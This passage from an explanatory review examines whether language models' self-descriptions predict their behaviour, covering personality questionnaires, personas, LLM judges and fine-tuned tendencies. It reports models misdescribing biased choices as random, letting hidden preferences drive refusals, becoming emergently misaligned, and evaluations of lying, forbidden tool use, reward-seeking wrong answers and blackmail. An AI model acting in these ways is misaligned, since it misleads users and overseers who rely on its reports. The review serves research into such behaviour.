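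The percentages published for each trait correspond to 84 significant links out of 350, of which 44 ran in the same direction as in humans. Chance alone would produce about 18 significant links, so the answers may have some relation to behaviour, although repeated runs of one model are so alike that the tests could overstate the number of real links. The direction of a link is also unpredictable. Higher self-rated agreeableness went with significantly less sycophancy in the six smaller models but significantly more in the six larger ones, so an agreeableness score would not help predict whether a new model will give in to its users.

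The largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, was the only model clearly above chance. Its links ran in the same direction as in humans 82% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer and larger models might do better still, but one good result out of 12 is weak evidence for that.

The test was also harsh in some ways. If a model's self-rated agreeableness reliably predicted less sycophancy, the rating would be a useful measure, but Han and colleagues would count it as a failure because more agreeable people tend to be more sycophantic. They also didn't give people the same tasks. In research on children and adults, broad self-ratings usually correlate with laboratory tasks at 0.20 or less, so people might not have done much better than the models.

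Correlations are also hard to detect within a single model, because post-training makes its self-descriptions steadier. They then vary little, and much of the remaining variation may be noise. The flanker task ranks people poorly for a similar reason. But the results were no clearer when Han and colleagues analysed all 12 models together. Nine of the 30 links were then significant. Four were in the direction expected from human research, four were in the opposite direction, and one concerned a trait for which that research gives no clear prediction.

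### Giving the model a personality

Researchers might be able to change a model's self-description and its behaviour together, even if the two don't match by default. One way to try this is persona prompting, which means instructing a model to answer as a described character. Han and colleagues, for example, told models to be a character who is "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", and tried three phrasings of the instruction.

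The persona changed the models' self-ratings much more than their behaviour. Each standard deviation of self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was in use by 37 to 81, depending on the phrasing. Each standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied those odds by only 0.95 to 1.38, where 1 means no relation. The top of that range was statistically significant, so the persona may have had a small effect on sycophancy under one phrasing. A disciplined, persistent persona likewise raised self-rated self-regulation without reliably changing how many cards the models turned over.

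Someone can be supportive and compassionate without changing their mind about a moral dilemma, so sycophancy may be a poor test of whether a model adopted the agreeable character. Contreras cites a study of 18 models by Serapio-García and colleagues in which persona prompts did change what models wrote in the expected ways. The safest conclusion from Han and colleagues' experiment is that a model's questionnaire answers can change a lot while its behaviour on a task that seems related barely changes.

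### A questionnaire written for language models

The Big Five Inventory has items on traits such as shyness and worry, which may not describe how one chatbot differs from another. If so, a mismatch between a model's scores and its behaviour could be due to the questionnaire, just as a form written for adults might be a poor measure of a toddler.

Contreras wrote the 300 new items to answer this objection. Of these, 240 were statements about a chatbot's habits, such as giving more background than the user asked for. The other 60 were the imagined requests with four possible replies. Contreras then used factor analysis, which finds items whose answers rise and fall together, to sort 100 of the statements into five groups:

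- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with their situation.
- **Deference:** keeping to the request and withholding one's own judgment.
- **Guardedness:** being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests.
- **Boldness:** being original, confident and opinionated.
- **Verbosity:** adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of more help.

The same five factors appeared in both halves of the data. When Contreras left out each of the 17 developers in turn, at least 90 of the 100 statements stayed with their original factor.

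To sample behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 messages like those ordinary users send. In one, the user asks how many litter boxes two cats need, and in another, the user mentions a plan to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes. Each model replied five times to each message, which gave the 2,500 replies described earlier. Nearly all of the 300 replies people rated had at least two raters. People and LLM judges used the same five statements, one of which was that the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked".

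These are the correlations across the 25 models:

| Factor | Self-report and humans | Same, corrected for random error | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
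| **Average** | **0.09** | | **0.13** | **0.51** |

Agreement between humans and judges averaged 0.51, so the models differ in ways that observers notice. The models' self-reports hardly reflected those differences. Their average correlation with human ratings was 0.09 (plausible range −0.07 to 0.18).

The human ratings contained a lot of random error, with reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, but this doesn't explain the result for most factors. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings, and self-reports could have correlated with them at up to 0.78 if both had measured the same thing, but the actual correlation was slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness, for example, was almost two standard deviations below the average model's, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

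Verbosity was a partial exception. Models' self-ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.40 with their behaviour, which is 71% of the maximum that the reliability of the measures allows, but the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-rated verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (a correlation of 0.12), and was somewhat better at predicting how often it offered further help (0.35). Models may therefore have some ability to report that they add things nobody asked for, but not that their replies are long.

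People and their observers usually agree on traits that, like verbosity, are easy to see and not strongly good or bad. Guardedness is also easy to see, yet models' self-reports of it didn't match their behaviour. Contreras suggests that post-training attaches more value to caution than to length, so models describe themselves as careful regardless of how they behave. This hypothesis doesn't easily explain why Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as so unguarded.

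### Did the new questionnaire settle the objection?

Contreras concludes that the problem is self-report, not borrowed human vocabulary, but the published scoring key gives some reason to doubt this. A model scores higher on responsiveness the more it disagrees with any of that factor's 29 statements. For example, it gains points for rejecting both the claim that it follows instructions exactly as given and the claim that it treats them as a starting point. All 26 deference statements are scored in the same direction. Both scales may therefore partly measure how readily a model disagrees in general. Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may make the scales look more consistent than they are.

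Guardedness has a different problem. The human raters judged only whether the model held back, but just six of the 16 guardedness statements are about refusing requests or treating them as risky. Others are about matters such as an impersonal tone. About two-thirds of the verbosity statements, by contrast, are about adding something the user didn't ask for, which is almost exactly what the raters judged. Self-report did best on verbosity, which is also the factor whose statements best match the rating.

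The choice of messages may matter too. Contreras's main analysis averaged the guardedness ratings over all 20 messages, including ones that left little room for caution, such as a question about the difference between a crocodile and an alligator. On the four messages chosen to bring out guardedness, such as a request for a thriller scene about getting a fake driving licence, self-report and human ratings correlated at 0.35. The plausible range still included zero, because each model had only six to nine ratings on these messages. The equivalent correlation for responsiveness was −0.42, so restricting the messages did not help in general.

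The new questionnaire weakens the objection, because its questions about chatbots' habits did not predict behaviour much better than questions about human personality. It doesn't remove the objection, because some of the scales combine statements that don't clearly belong together. Questions tied to one task can predict behaviour better.

### Why agreement with LLM judges can mislead

Developers often use LLM judges because they can rate thousands of replies quickly and cheaply. In Contreras's study, the judges were a reasonable substitute for people for comparing models' average scores. On the 300 replies that both rated, the judges' and people's average scores for each model correlated at 0.78 for guardedness, but only 0.38 for deference. Their ratings of individual replies agreed less, with correlations from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness.

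Judges can also agree with people for the wrong reasons. Their verbosity ratings were close to a word count, correlating at 0.87 with the number of words in the reply, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People may not think a long reply to a complicated question says more than the user asked for.

The results for responsiveness are more worrying. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against LLM judges would think it was well supported, even though it is a poor guide to how responsive the models seem to people.

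More judges wouldn't correct a bias they all share, just as asking more relatives from one household doesn't correct a shared opinion of a child. The models that answer the questionnaire and the models that judge the replies may have learned similar ideas of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Contreras tested whether both groups of models were responding to length, formatting and exclamation marks. Adjusting for these raised the correlation between self-report and judges from 0.53 to 0.67, so whatever they have in common is harder to measure than these features.

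The evidence for a shared bias is suggestive at best. Imagine that self-report, human ratings and judges' ratings all reflect one quality, and correlate with it at s, h and j, none of them negative. If nothing else connects them, then:

- self-report and humans correlate at s × h
- self-report and judges correlate at s × j
- humans and judges correlate at h × j

Multiplying the last two gives s × h × j². Since j² can't be more than 1, if a single shared quality explains all three correlations, the one between self-report and humans must be at least as high as this product, which is 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation was 0.18, so self-report and judges may share something that people do not. However, the plausible range for the shortfall includes zero, so a single shared quality could still explain all three correlations.

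A direct comparison of 0.53 with 0.18 gives a p-value of 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But Contreras made the comparison for one factor out of five, and the result would not be significant after a correction for that. An earlier version of the paper reported stronger evidence for the shared bias, before Contreras corrected an error in how the questionnaire was scored.

### The limits of 25 models

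The individual correlations are imprecise because the study covers only 25 models. Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40, the figure for verbosity. The study can therefore show that self-report predicts behaviour poorly on average, but not that verbosity is a real exception.

The 25 models are also not independent cases, because 12 of them came from four developers: four from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two from DeepSeek. Leaving out OpenAI's models changed the verbosity factor considerably, but leaving out any one developer did not reverse any of the larger correlations.

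Researchers can create more cases by giving one model many personalities. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) made 500 chatbots to study whether questionnaires can check that a chatbot has the personality its developer designed. A correlation across 500 cases has a margin of error of only about ±0.09, but it shows whether self-report reflects differences in instructions, so it can't replace a comparison of separately trained models.

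### Declared and enacted values

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that models declare with those they act on. Ten models and 47 American adults completed a questionnaire about ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They also read real requests for advice from Reddit and repeatedly chose among four actions, each expressing a different value.

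The researchers then correlated the two profiles across the ten values. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, so neither group's stated priorities closely matched those shown in its choices. With only ten values, the plausible range around 0.32 is about −0.4 to 0.8, so the figures don't show that models are less consistent than people.

The models' choices were also almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, so a questionnaire couldn't predict which models would act differently from the others. Individual people differed widely, yet their average profile of choices correlated at 0.99 with the models' average. The situations themselves may partly explain this similarity, since some advice, such as paying off a debt, may be sensible whatever the adviser's values are.

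Rewording the prompt changed the questionnaire scores more than it changed the choices. The scores typically varied by 9.3% of their average between versions of the prompt, and the choices by 2.5%. A researcher who wants a stable description of a model's values should therefore prefer observing its choices to giving it a questionnaire.

Huang and colleagues also told four models to answer as a person who strongly holds a given value. The models picked the action that expressed this value nearly as often as when the researchers asked them to identify that action. The largest average drop was 3.9%, for Gemini. So a persona can strongly affect a model's choices when, unlike Han and colleagues' agreeable character, it names the value that the options express.

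The general principles a model endorses don't always predict its specific choices either. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then had them choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. Across 23 such topics, moving from the general question to a specific one changed the probability of favouring a given principle by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Not every change is a contradiction. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but a specific version required sacrificing two, and a model could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second.

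### Prejudice and preferences

Jung and colleagues compared language models' scores on tests of prejudice with their behaviour in tasks where bias could harm real users. The models wrote reference letters for men and women and recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people who were moving house. The tests looked sound when compared with each other. For example, models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, as people do. But neither score predicted the corresponding behaviour, and some correlations were negative, so models with less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in the task.

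A model may learn in post-training to reject openly sexist statements and still use different adjectives for men and women in the letters it writes. A low sexism score on the questionnaire would then be falsely reassuring. The negative correlations come from 17 models, several from the same families, and are too imprecise to show that models with lower scores write more biased letters.

Models can also have consistent preferences that don't affect how well they work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. A ranking based on some of these choices predicted the others with 94% accuracy. They then asked each model for essays, translations and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text was the best.

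LLM judges that didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, where 50% means no difference. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, the judges preferred the resulting text to an ordinary one 76.8% of the time. Some of this advantage could come from length, since these texts were longer and the judges tended to favour longer texts. Still, the models had room to do better and the judges could detect a difference.

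The models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful that almost anyone would object to. The judges preferred those texts only 40.5% of the time over texts written with no outcome promised. But the models' own rankings of the other outcomes did not predict how well they wrote.

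## Conditions in which a model's self-report matches its behaviour

Han and colleagues found little relation between models' personality scores and their behaviour, but they asked broad questions, and the models answered them in a separate conversation from the task. Other studies found that self-reports matched behaviour much more closely when the researchers asked about a specific act, kept the answers in the model's context during the task, or trained a strong tendency into the model.

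### Specific questions in the same conversation

Kocielnik and colleagues gave eleven models four tasks. Three were close to those Han and colleagues used: the card game, the test of honesty about confidence, and the word-sorting test of stereotyping, or implicit bias. The fourth measured sycophancy with a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people hear others' answers before giving their own.

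The questionnaire followed the theory of planned behaviour, so it asked about the task instead of personality in general. Each task had two versions of the questionnaire, each about a different policy. For the card game, one version concerned avoiding losses and the other concerned pursuing gains. Kocielnik and colleagues scored how well the model's behaviour fitted the policy it had been asked about. The prompts contained no instruction to act consistently with the answers.

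When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. The best Big Five trait for each of these tasks correlated at no more than 0.07. Of the 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task in a single model, only three were statistically significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction to that expected.

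The average correlation over the three tasks was 0.40, close to the 0.47 or so that Kocielnik and colleagues cite for people. But people usually act days or months after filling in a questionnaire, whereas these models had their answers in the prompt while they did the task. The correlation also varied greatly between models. Averaged over all four tasks, it was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

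### Telling priming from a lasting tendency

A model's self-report could match its behaviour within one conversation for two reasons. The model may have a lasting tendency that affects both, or the questionnaire may prime the behaviour. For example, a model that has just rated how much it intends to resist other people's opinions may resist them because the questionnaire and its answers are still in its context.

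To test whether a lasting tendency or priming explained the correlation, Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, keeping the temperature, random seed and general instructions the same. Of the two, only a lasting tendency should still produce a correlation. They also correlated each model's answers in one arrangement with its answers in the other, and did the same for its behaviour, to see whether the answers or the behaviour had changed.

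| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Stability of answers | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The match for sycophancy disappeared because the models' behaviour changed between the two arrangements while their self-descriptions stayed much the same. Their behaviour in one arrangement was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. For the largest Qwen model, though, the correlation was −0.96, so the conditions that scored highest in one arrangement tended to score lowest in the other. Asking a model whether it will stand its ground may therefore affect whether it does so in that conversation, but its answer is little help in predicting what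 it will do in another.

For honesty, most of the correlation between self-report and behaviour remained when they were measured in separate conversations. Treating the stability figures as rough reliabilities gives a maximum expected correlation of √(0.81 × 0.45), or about 0.60, and the observed correlation was 0.53. However, the two versions of the honesty questionnaire concern policies that are not opposites. If one version tends to produce both higher ratings and higher behaviour scores, ratings and behaviour will correlate even if the model has no insight into its own honesty. Kocielnik and colleagues call this result provisional for a related reason.

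The correlation for implicit bias was negative in both arrangements, so models that expressed a stronger intention to sort words without bias sorted them more stereotypically. With this design, a model that always endorsed fairness and always sorted by stereotype could produce the negative correlation, because it would score high on intention and low on behaviour in the version about fairness, and the reverse in the other version. Kocielnik and colleagues count the result as consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a prejudice sometimes show more of it. But someone who took the model's answer at face value would be misled about its behaviour.

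Only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations. The largest Qwen model's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Testing a model in a new conversation is therefore a better way to predict how it will behave with users, who don't normally give it a questionnaire first.

### Tendencies that come from fine-tuning

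Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a narrow set of examples. It lets researchers create a tendency and then check whether the model can report it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to make risky choices and then asked them how they chose between lotteries. The models described themselves as risk-seeking, although they had not been trained to describe themselves. Betley and colleagues called this ability behavioural self-awareness. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives another example from the same work, in which a model trained on examples of insecure code could state that it writes insecure code.

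The reports can also be precise. Plunkett and colleagues, in a study also described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using random weights, such as giving a flat's light twice as much weight as its rent. The models could report these weights accurately without being shown any of their own choices, and further training improved the reports. However, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. The improved reports may therefore partly describe the model as it was before that training.

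A model can acquire behavioural self-awareness with little retraining. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) produced it with a single very small add-on to a model's weights, and reproduced the behavioural effect by adding one fixed numerical pattern to the model's internal activity. Each pattern was specific to one kind of behaviour, so a model that can report its appetite for risk may be unable to report other tendencies.

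### Self-ratings of harm

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether a model's self-reports follow its behaviour as it gets worse and then better. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault can make it harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. To produce this effect, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the damage.

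To measure harm, they gave each model 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse, stereotypes or dangerous advice, collected ten replies to each, and kept only the most harmful. They also asked each model to rate itself in four ways. In one of these, the model answered an unrelated question in either of two languages, each of which stood for a trait such as harmless or harmful. Finally, they asked what the model would prefer to do in hypothetical situations. All scores run from 0 to 1, and these are averages over the three sizes:

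| Fine-tuning | Measured harm | Self-rated harm | Harmful intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Then correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The original models scored 0.07 for measured harm and close to zero on the other two measures. Across all 15 models, self-rated and measured harm had a rank correlation of 0.79, far above the average of 0.09 that Contreras found between self-reports and human ratings. After fine-tuning, these models ranged from almost harmless to very harmful, which makes them much easier to rank than 25 ordinary assistants. The 15 models also came from only three originals.

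The self-ratings were least accurate when a developer would most want to rely on them, to check whether a repair had worked. After the correct trivia answers, measured harm fell from 0.80 to 0.18 in the full-sized model, but only from an average of 0.67 to about 0.56 in the two smaller models. Self-rated harm averaged 0.14 over the three sizes, so the two smaller models' self-ratings can't have averaged more than 0.21 and would have falsely reassured a developer.

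Some of the match may also have little to do with self-knowledge. A model trained to give wrong answers might call itself harmful because that is the wrong answer. This could explain why the trivia models chose harmful intentions so much more often than the code models. It is a less convincing explanation for the code models' own ratings. Their training contained no wrong answers to questions, but they still rated themselves as more harmful than the original models did.

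### A trained habit that a model could not list

Fine-tuning can also produce a habit that the model doesn't report. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients, and another received a reward for leaving them out. Neither version's training mentioned a ban. The original model left out all five ingredients for 4 of 100 new dishes, and the trained versions did so for about 90.

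Agarwal then asked the models to list the ingredients they would use, followed by any that a traditional chef would use but they would avoid. The trained versions named an average of 0.16 and 0.07 of the five banned ingredients, compared with 0.48 for the original. The trained versions' low averages are more revealing than the fall from 0.48, because these versions had a ban to report. The original had none, so the fall does not mean that training destroyed self-knowledge the model once had.

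The training seems to have suppressed the names of the banned ingredients. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would use, the original model named at least one of the five for 93% of dishes, but the trained versions did so for only 36% and 14%. A model has to write these names to report the ban, whereas a model trained to take risks can call itself risk-seeking without using words it has learned to avoid. Adding 20 training examples in which the model listed all five ingredients did not help.

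A more direct question appeared to work better. Agarwal asked which ingredients the model would personally use, and compared the answer with the recipe it wrote. In 87.8% of cases, the answer correctly predicted whether each of the five ingredients would appear. Guessing only from how often each ingredient appears would have been right in 77.4%. However, garlic was absent from only 19% of the recipes in this comparison, which is impossible for a model that omits all five ingredients from about 90% of its recipes. The 87.8% may therefore not come from a model that obeyed the ban. Even if it does, listing ingredients is almost the same task as writing the recipe.

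### Preferences and advice

Models' stated preferences can predict the advice they give. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five leading models to choose between every pair of 72 possible recipients of donations. They ranked the recipients from these choices using Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two recipients to give to. The rankings based on stated preferences and on advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models instead divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91.

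These correlations are so high partly because the questions are similar. The model may answer "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" using the same associations from training, even if it is not pursuing a goal. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own preference.

The models' preferences also predicted their refusals, which are less similar to the original question. All five models more often refused to give advice when the recipients ranked low in their preferences, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. In nearly all refusals involving the most preferred recipients, three of the models said the choice was the user's personal decision, but they gave this reason in only 51 to 61% of refusals involving the least preferred. Users would not know that the model's own preferences affected whether it helped them.

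Preferences had much less influence on how well the models did on tasks. Slama and colleagues gave them reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked the recipient highly, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relation. In one of the two that improved, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients. On longer tasks that required tools such as web search, they found no effect, but they tested too few cases to detect a small one. Zhou and Ackerman similarly found that models' preferences among outcomes did not predict how well they wrote.

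A model's preferences can also affect choices that should not depend on them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In a separate conversation, they asked each model to choose at random between two activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models more often chose the activities they had rated highly. The bias remained when the models had a tool for reading the computer's clock, which they could have used to make a random choice. The models' stated preferences therefore predicted their choices, although the models mostly misdescribed those choices as random.

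*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) measured how well models report the reasons for their choices. In one set of problems, a model chose between two drugs that were each low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and then named the most important attribute. Freedman and Toni estimated a weight for each attribute from the model's earlier choices, and these weights predicted 80% of its new choices. In 61% of cases, the model named the attribute that the weights implied was most important. This figure ranged from 37% for a small GPT-5 model choosing software to 85% for a larger one choosing policies.

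The implied attribute depends on each attribute's weight and on how much the options differ on that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety has a weight of 1.5. If one drug is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the choice and safety contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3. A model that names efficacy, the attribute it generally weights most heavily, is then scored as wrong. The weights also fail to predict a fifth of the choices. Models rarely named a plainly irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so their explanations contain some information about their choices.

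### How the answer options change the gap

The apparent gap between a model's stated values and its choices also depends on whether the model may decline to take a side. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and creativity, they considered more important. It ranked 16 values from the models' answers, and again from their choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas.

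When the models had to choose a side in both parts, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely across models. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose for many models, and for the largest Llama 3.1 model it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. If a model ranks two values equally, forcing it to choose between them produces an arbitrary answer, and enough such answers can distort the ranking.

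When the dilemmas allowed the same answers, the correlation instead dropped to around zero or below, as many models chose the neutral option so often that few other choices remained. Those choices were too few to produce a reliable ranking, so the drop doesn't show that the models' values and behaviour conflicted. The higher correlations also need caution. At least 48% of each model's abstract answers were neutral, so its stated ranking reflects only the comparisons where it gave a non-neutral answer.

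Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of 16 abstract values into its instructions before the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to its ranking, and it made the match worse for all the Claude models. Giving a model its self-description doesn't reliably change its behaviour when the model must work out how abstract values apply to a dilemma.

### Personas in written text

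Persona prompts can make a model's questionnaire scores match what it writes. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) instructed models to answer as characters with one of nine levels of a Big Five trait. They described each level with adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative" and qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". Each model completed a 300-item personality questionnaire as 2,250 different characters. Four of the models also wrote social media posts as the same characters, and a separate program estimated personality from the posts.

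The questionnaire scores and the estimates from the posts correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in a study of people. However, the persona instruction came before both the questionnaire and the posts. For nearly all the models, the instructed level correlated with the questionnaire score at 0.80 or higher on average, and with the estimate from the posts at 0.68 to 0.82. If these correlations were 0.85 and 0.75, and nothing else linked the questionnaire to the posts, the two would still correlate at 0.85 × 0.75, or 0.64. The questionnaire may therefore measure little more than whether the model followed its instructions. Characters that range from extremely calm to extremely anxious also differ more than ordinary people do, which raises the correlation.

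This result is compatible with Han and colleagues' finding that an agreeable persona barely changed sycophancy. A model that plays an extremely anxious character can follow the instruction by writing words like "stressed" and "nervous", which the program counts as signs of anxiety. An agreeable persona gives no such clear guidance on moral dilemmas. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar pattern with 30 detailed characters and separate conversations. The characters usually made the models' self-reports more stable, but did not make self-report match behaviour in any model where the two didn't already match.

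Whether a persona affects a model's behaviour seems to depend on whether the model can tell from the description what the character would do. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) found that making models less conscientious lowered their scores on tests of knowledge, truthfulness and ethics. A careless character would plausibly give worse answers on such tests.

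### Conditions that recur

Self-reports matched behaviour best when the question closely resembled the behaviour, as with advice on donations or intentions for a particular task. The closest matches are also the least informative, because a model that names the charity it prefers has almost given the advice already. In Slama and colleagues' results, the match weakened quickly as the behaviour became less similar to the question. It was strongest for advice, weaker for refusals and almost absent for the quality of the work.

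A model's self-report also keeps matching its behaviour beyond one conversation only if the behaviour is stable when the questionnaire isn't in the conversation. Stability isn't sufficient, since word-sorting was the models' most stable behaviour and their self-reports about it were in the wrong direction.

Many of the strongest matches came from models that researchers had deliberately made different, by fine-tuning them or giving them extreme personas. In those studies, the differences were large and a known cause affected both the self-report and the behaviour. Someone choosing between ordinary assistants can't rely on either condition, and Contreras found almost no relation between self-report and behaviour among such assistants.

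## Whether a model's self-description is about that model or about AI assistants in general

A model's self-report can match its behaviour without containing information specific to that model. AI assistants behave alike in many ways, so a description of a typical assistant will often fit any one of them. Psychologists have long faced the same problem when they study how well people judge each other.

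### Describing a typical seven-year-old

Suppose a father who is rarely at home has to say on how many days in the past fortnight his seven-year-old son did five things. He doesn't know, so he gives the figures for a typical seven-year-old. The boy's mother has paid more attention. These are invented numbers:

| | Typical child | The boy | Father's answer | Mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
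| Argued | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Fidgeted | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Worried | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Cried | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Hit someone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The father's answers correlate with the boy's behaviour at 0.86, almost as high as the mother's 0.96. Subtracting the typical child's figures from every column turns the father's answers into five zeros and the mother's into 0, −1, 2, −1 and 0. The mother's remaining figures correlate at 0.87 with the boy's real departures from the average.

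*Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* (Tissera, Lydon and Human, 2022) calls these two kinds of accuracy normative and distinctive. Normative accuracy means seeing how someone resembles the average person, and distinctive accuracy means seeing how they differ from the average person. The father has only the normative kind. If he were describing an adult, his answers would probably be flattering, because people report more good traits than bad ones, which makes the average personality profile desirable.

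The distinction goes back to the psychologist Lee Cronbach. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, cites evidence that judges predict a stranger better by describing a typical member of the stranger's group than by trying to describe the individual. The mathematics shows why. Suppose people's real departures from the average have a standard deviation of 1, and a judge's guesses about them correlate with the truth at 0.2. If the guesses have a standard deviation of s, the average squared error is

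s² + 1 − 2 × 0.2 × s

A judge who calls everyone average (s = 0) has an error of 1. A judge whose guesses vary as much as people really do (s = 1) has an error of 1.6. The best possible spread (s = 0.2) gives an error of 0.96, only slightly better than calling everyone average. A judge who knows a little about individuals can therefore predict worse than one who knows nothing about them and always guesses the average.

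In *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others* (2026), people's descriptions of their own personalities correlated with their mothers' descriptions of them at 0.47. When the researchers removed the average profile, it fell to 0.29. The usual correlation of 0.28 between informants on a child's problems doesn't need this adjustment, because it is calculated across children. If every parent described a typical child, every child would have the same score and the correlation would disappear.

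### Predicting behaviour in nine evaluations

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar made a similar separation for language models. They tested six smaller models and three of the leading models of mid-2026: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested each leading model twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning before its answers, giving 12 entries in total.

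Eight of the nine evaluations measured conduct:

- discriminating in decisions such as loans and parole
- dropping a correct answer when the user disagrees
- choosing an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points
- lying under pressure
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer
- passing that customer to a human
- blackmail and similar acts in extreme scenarios

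The ninth measured accuracy on exam questions.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the one where the user disagrees with a correct answer, for example, the conditions are academic subjects, and a model might give way more often in law than in physics. The researchers measured how often each model gave way in each subject, then asked it how often it would do so in 100 such situations. For each model and evaluation, they correlated the predicted and measured rates across the conditions, then averaged the correlations. A model that gave the same prediction for every condition scored zero.

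| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| **Description of the situation** | |
| Model's answer about itself | 0.04 |
| Model's answer about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| **Model's measured rates in other conditions** | |
| Model's answer about itself | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's answer about the model | 0.28 |
| **Exact test questions** | |
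| Model's answer about itself | 0.24 |
| Model's answer about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| **No questions to any model** | |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself never gave the best one.

### What each control rules out

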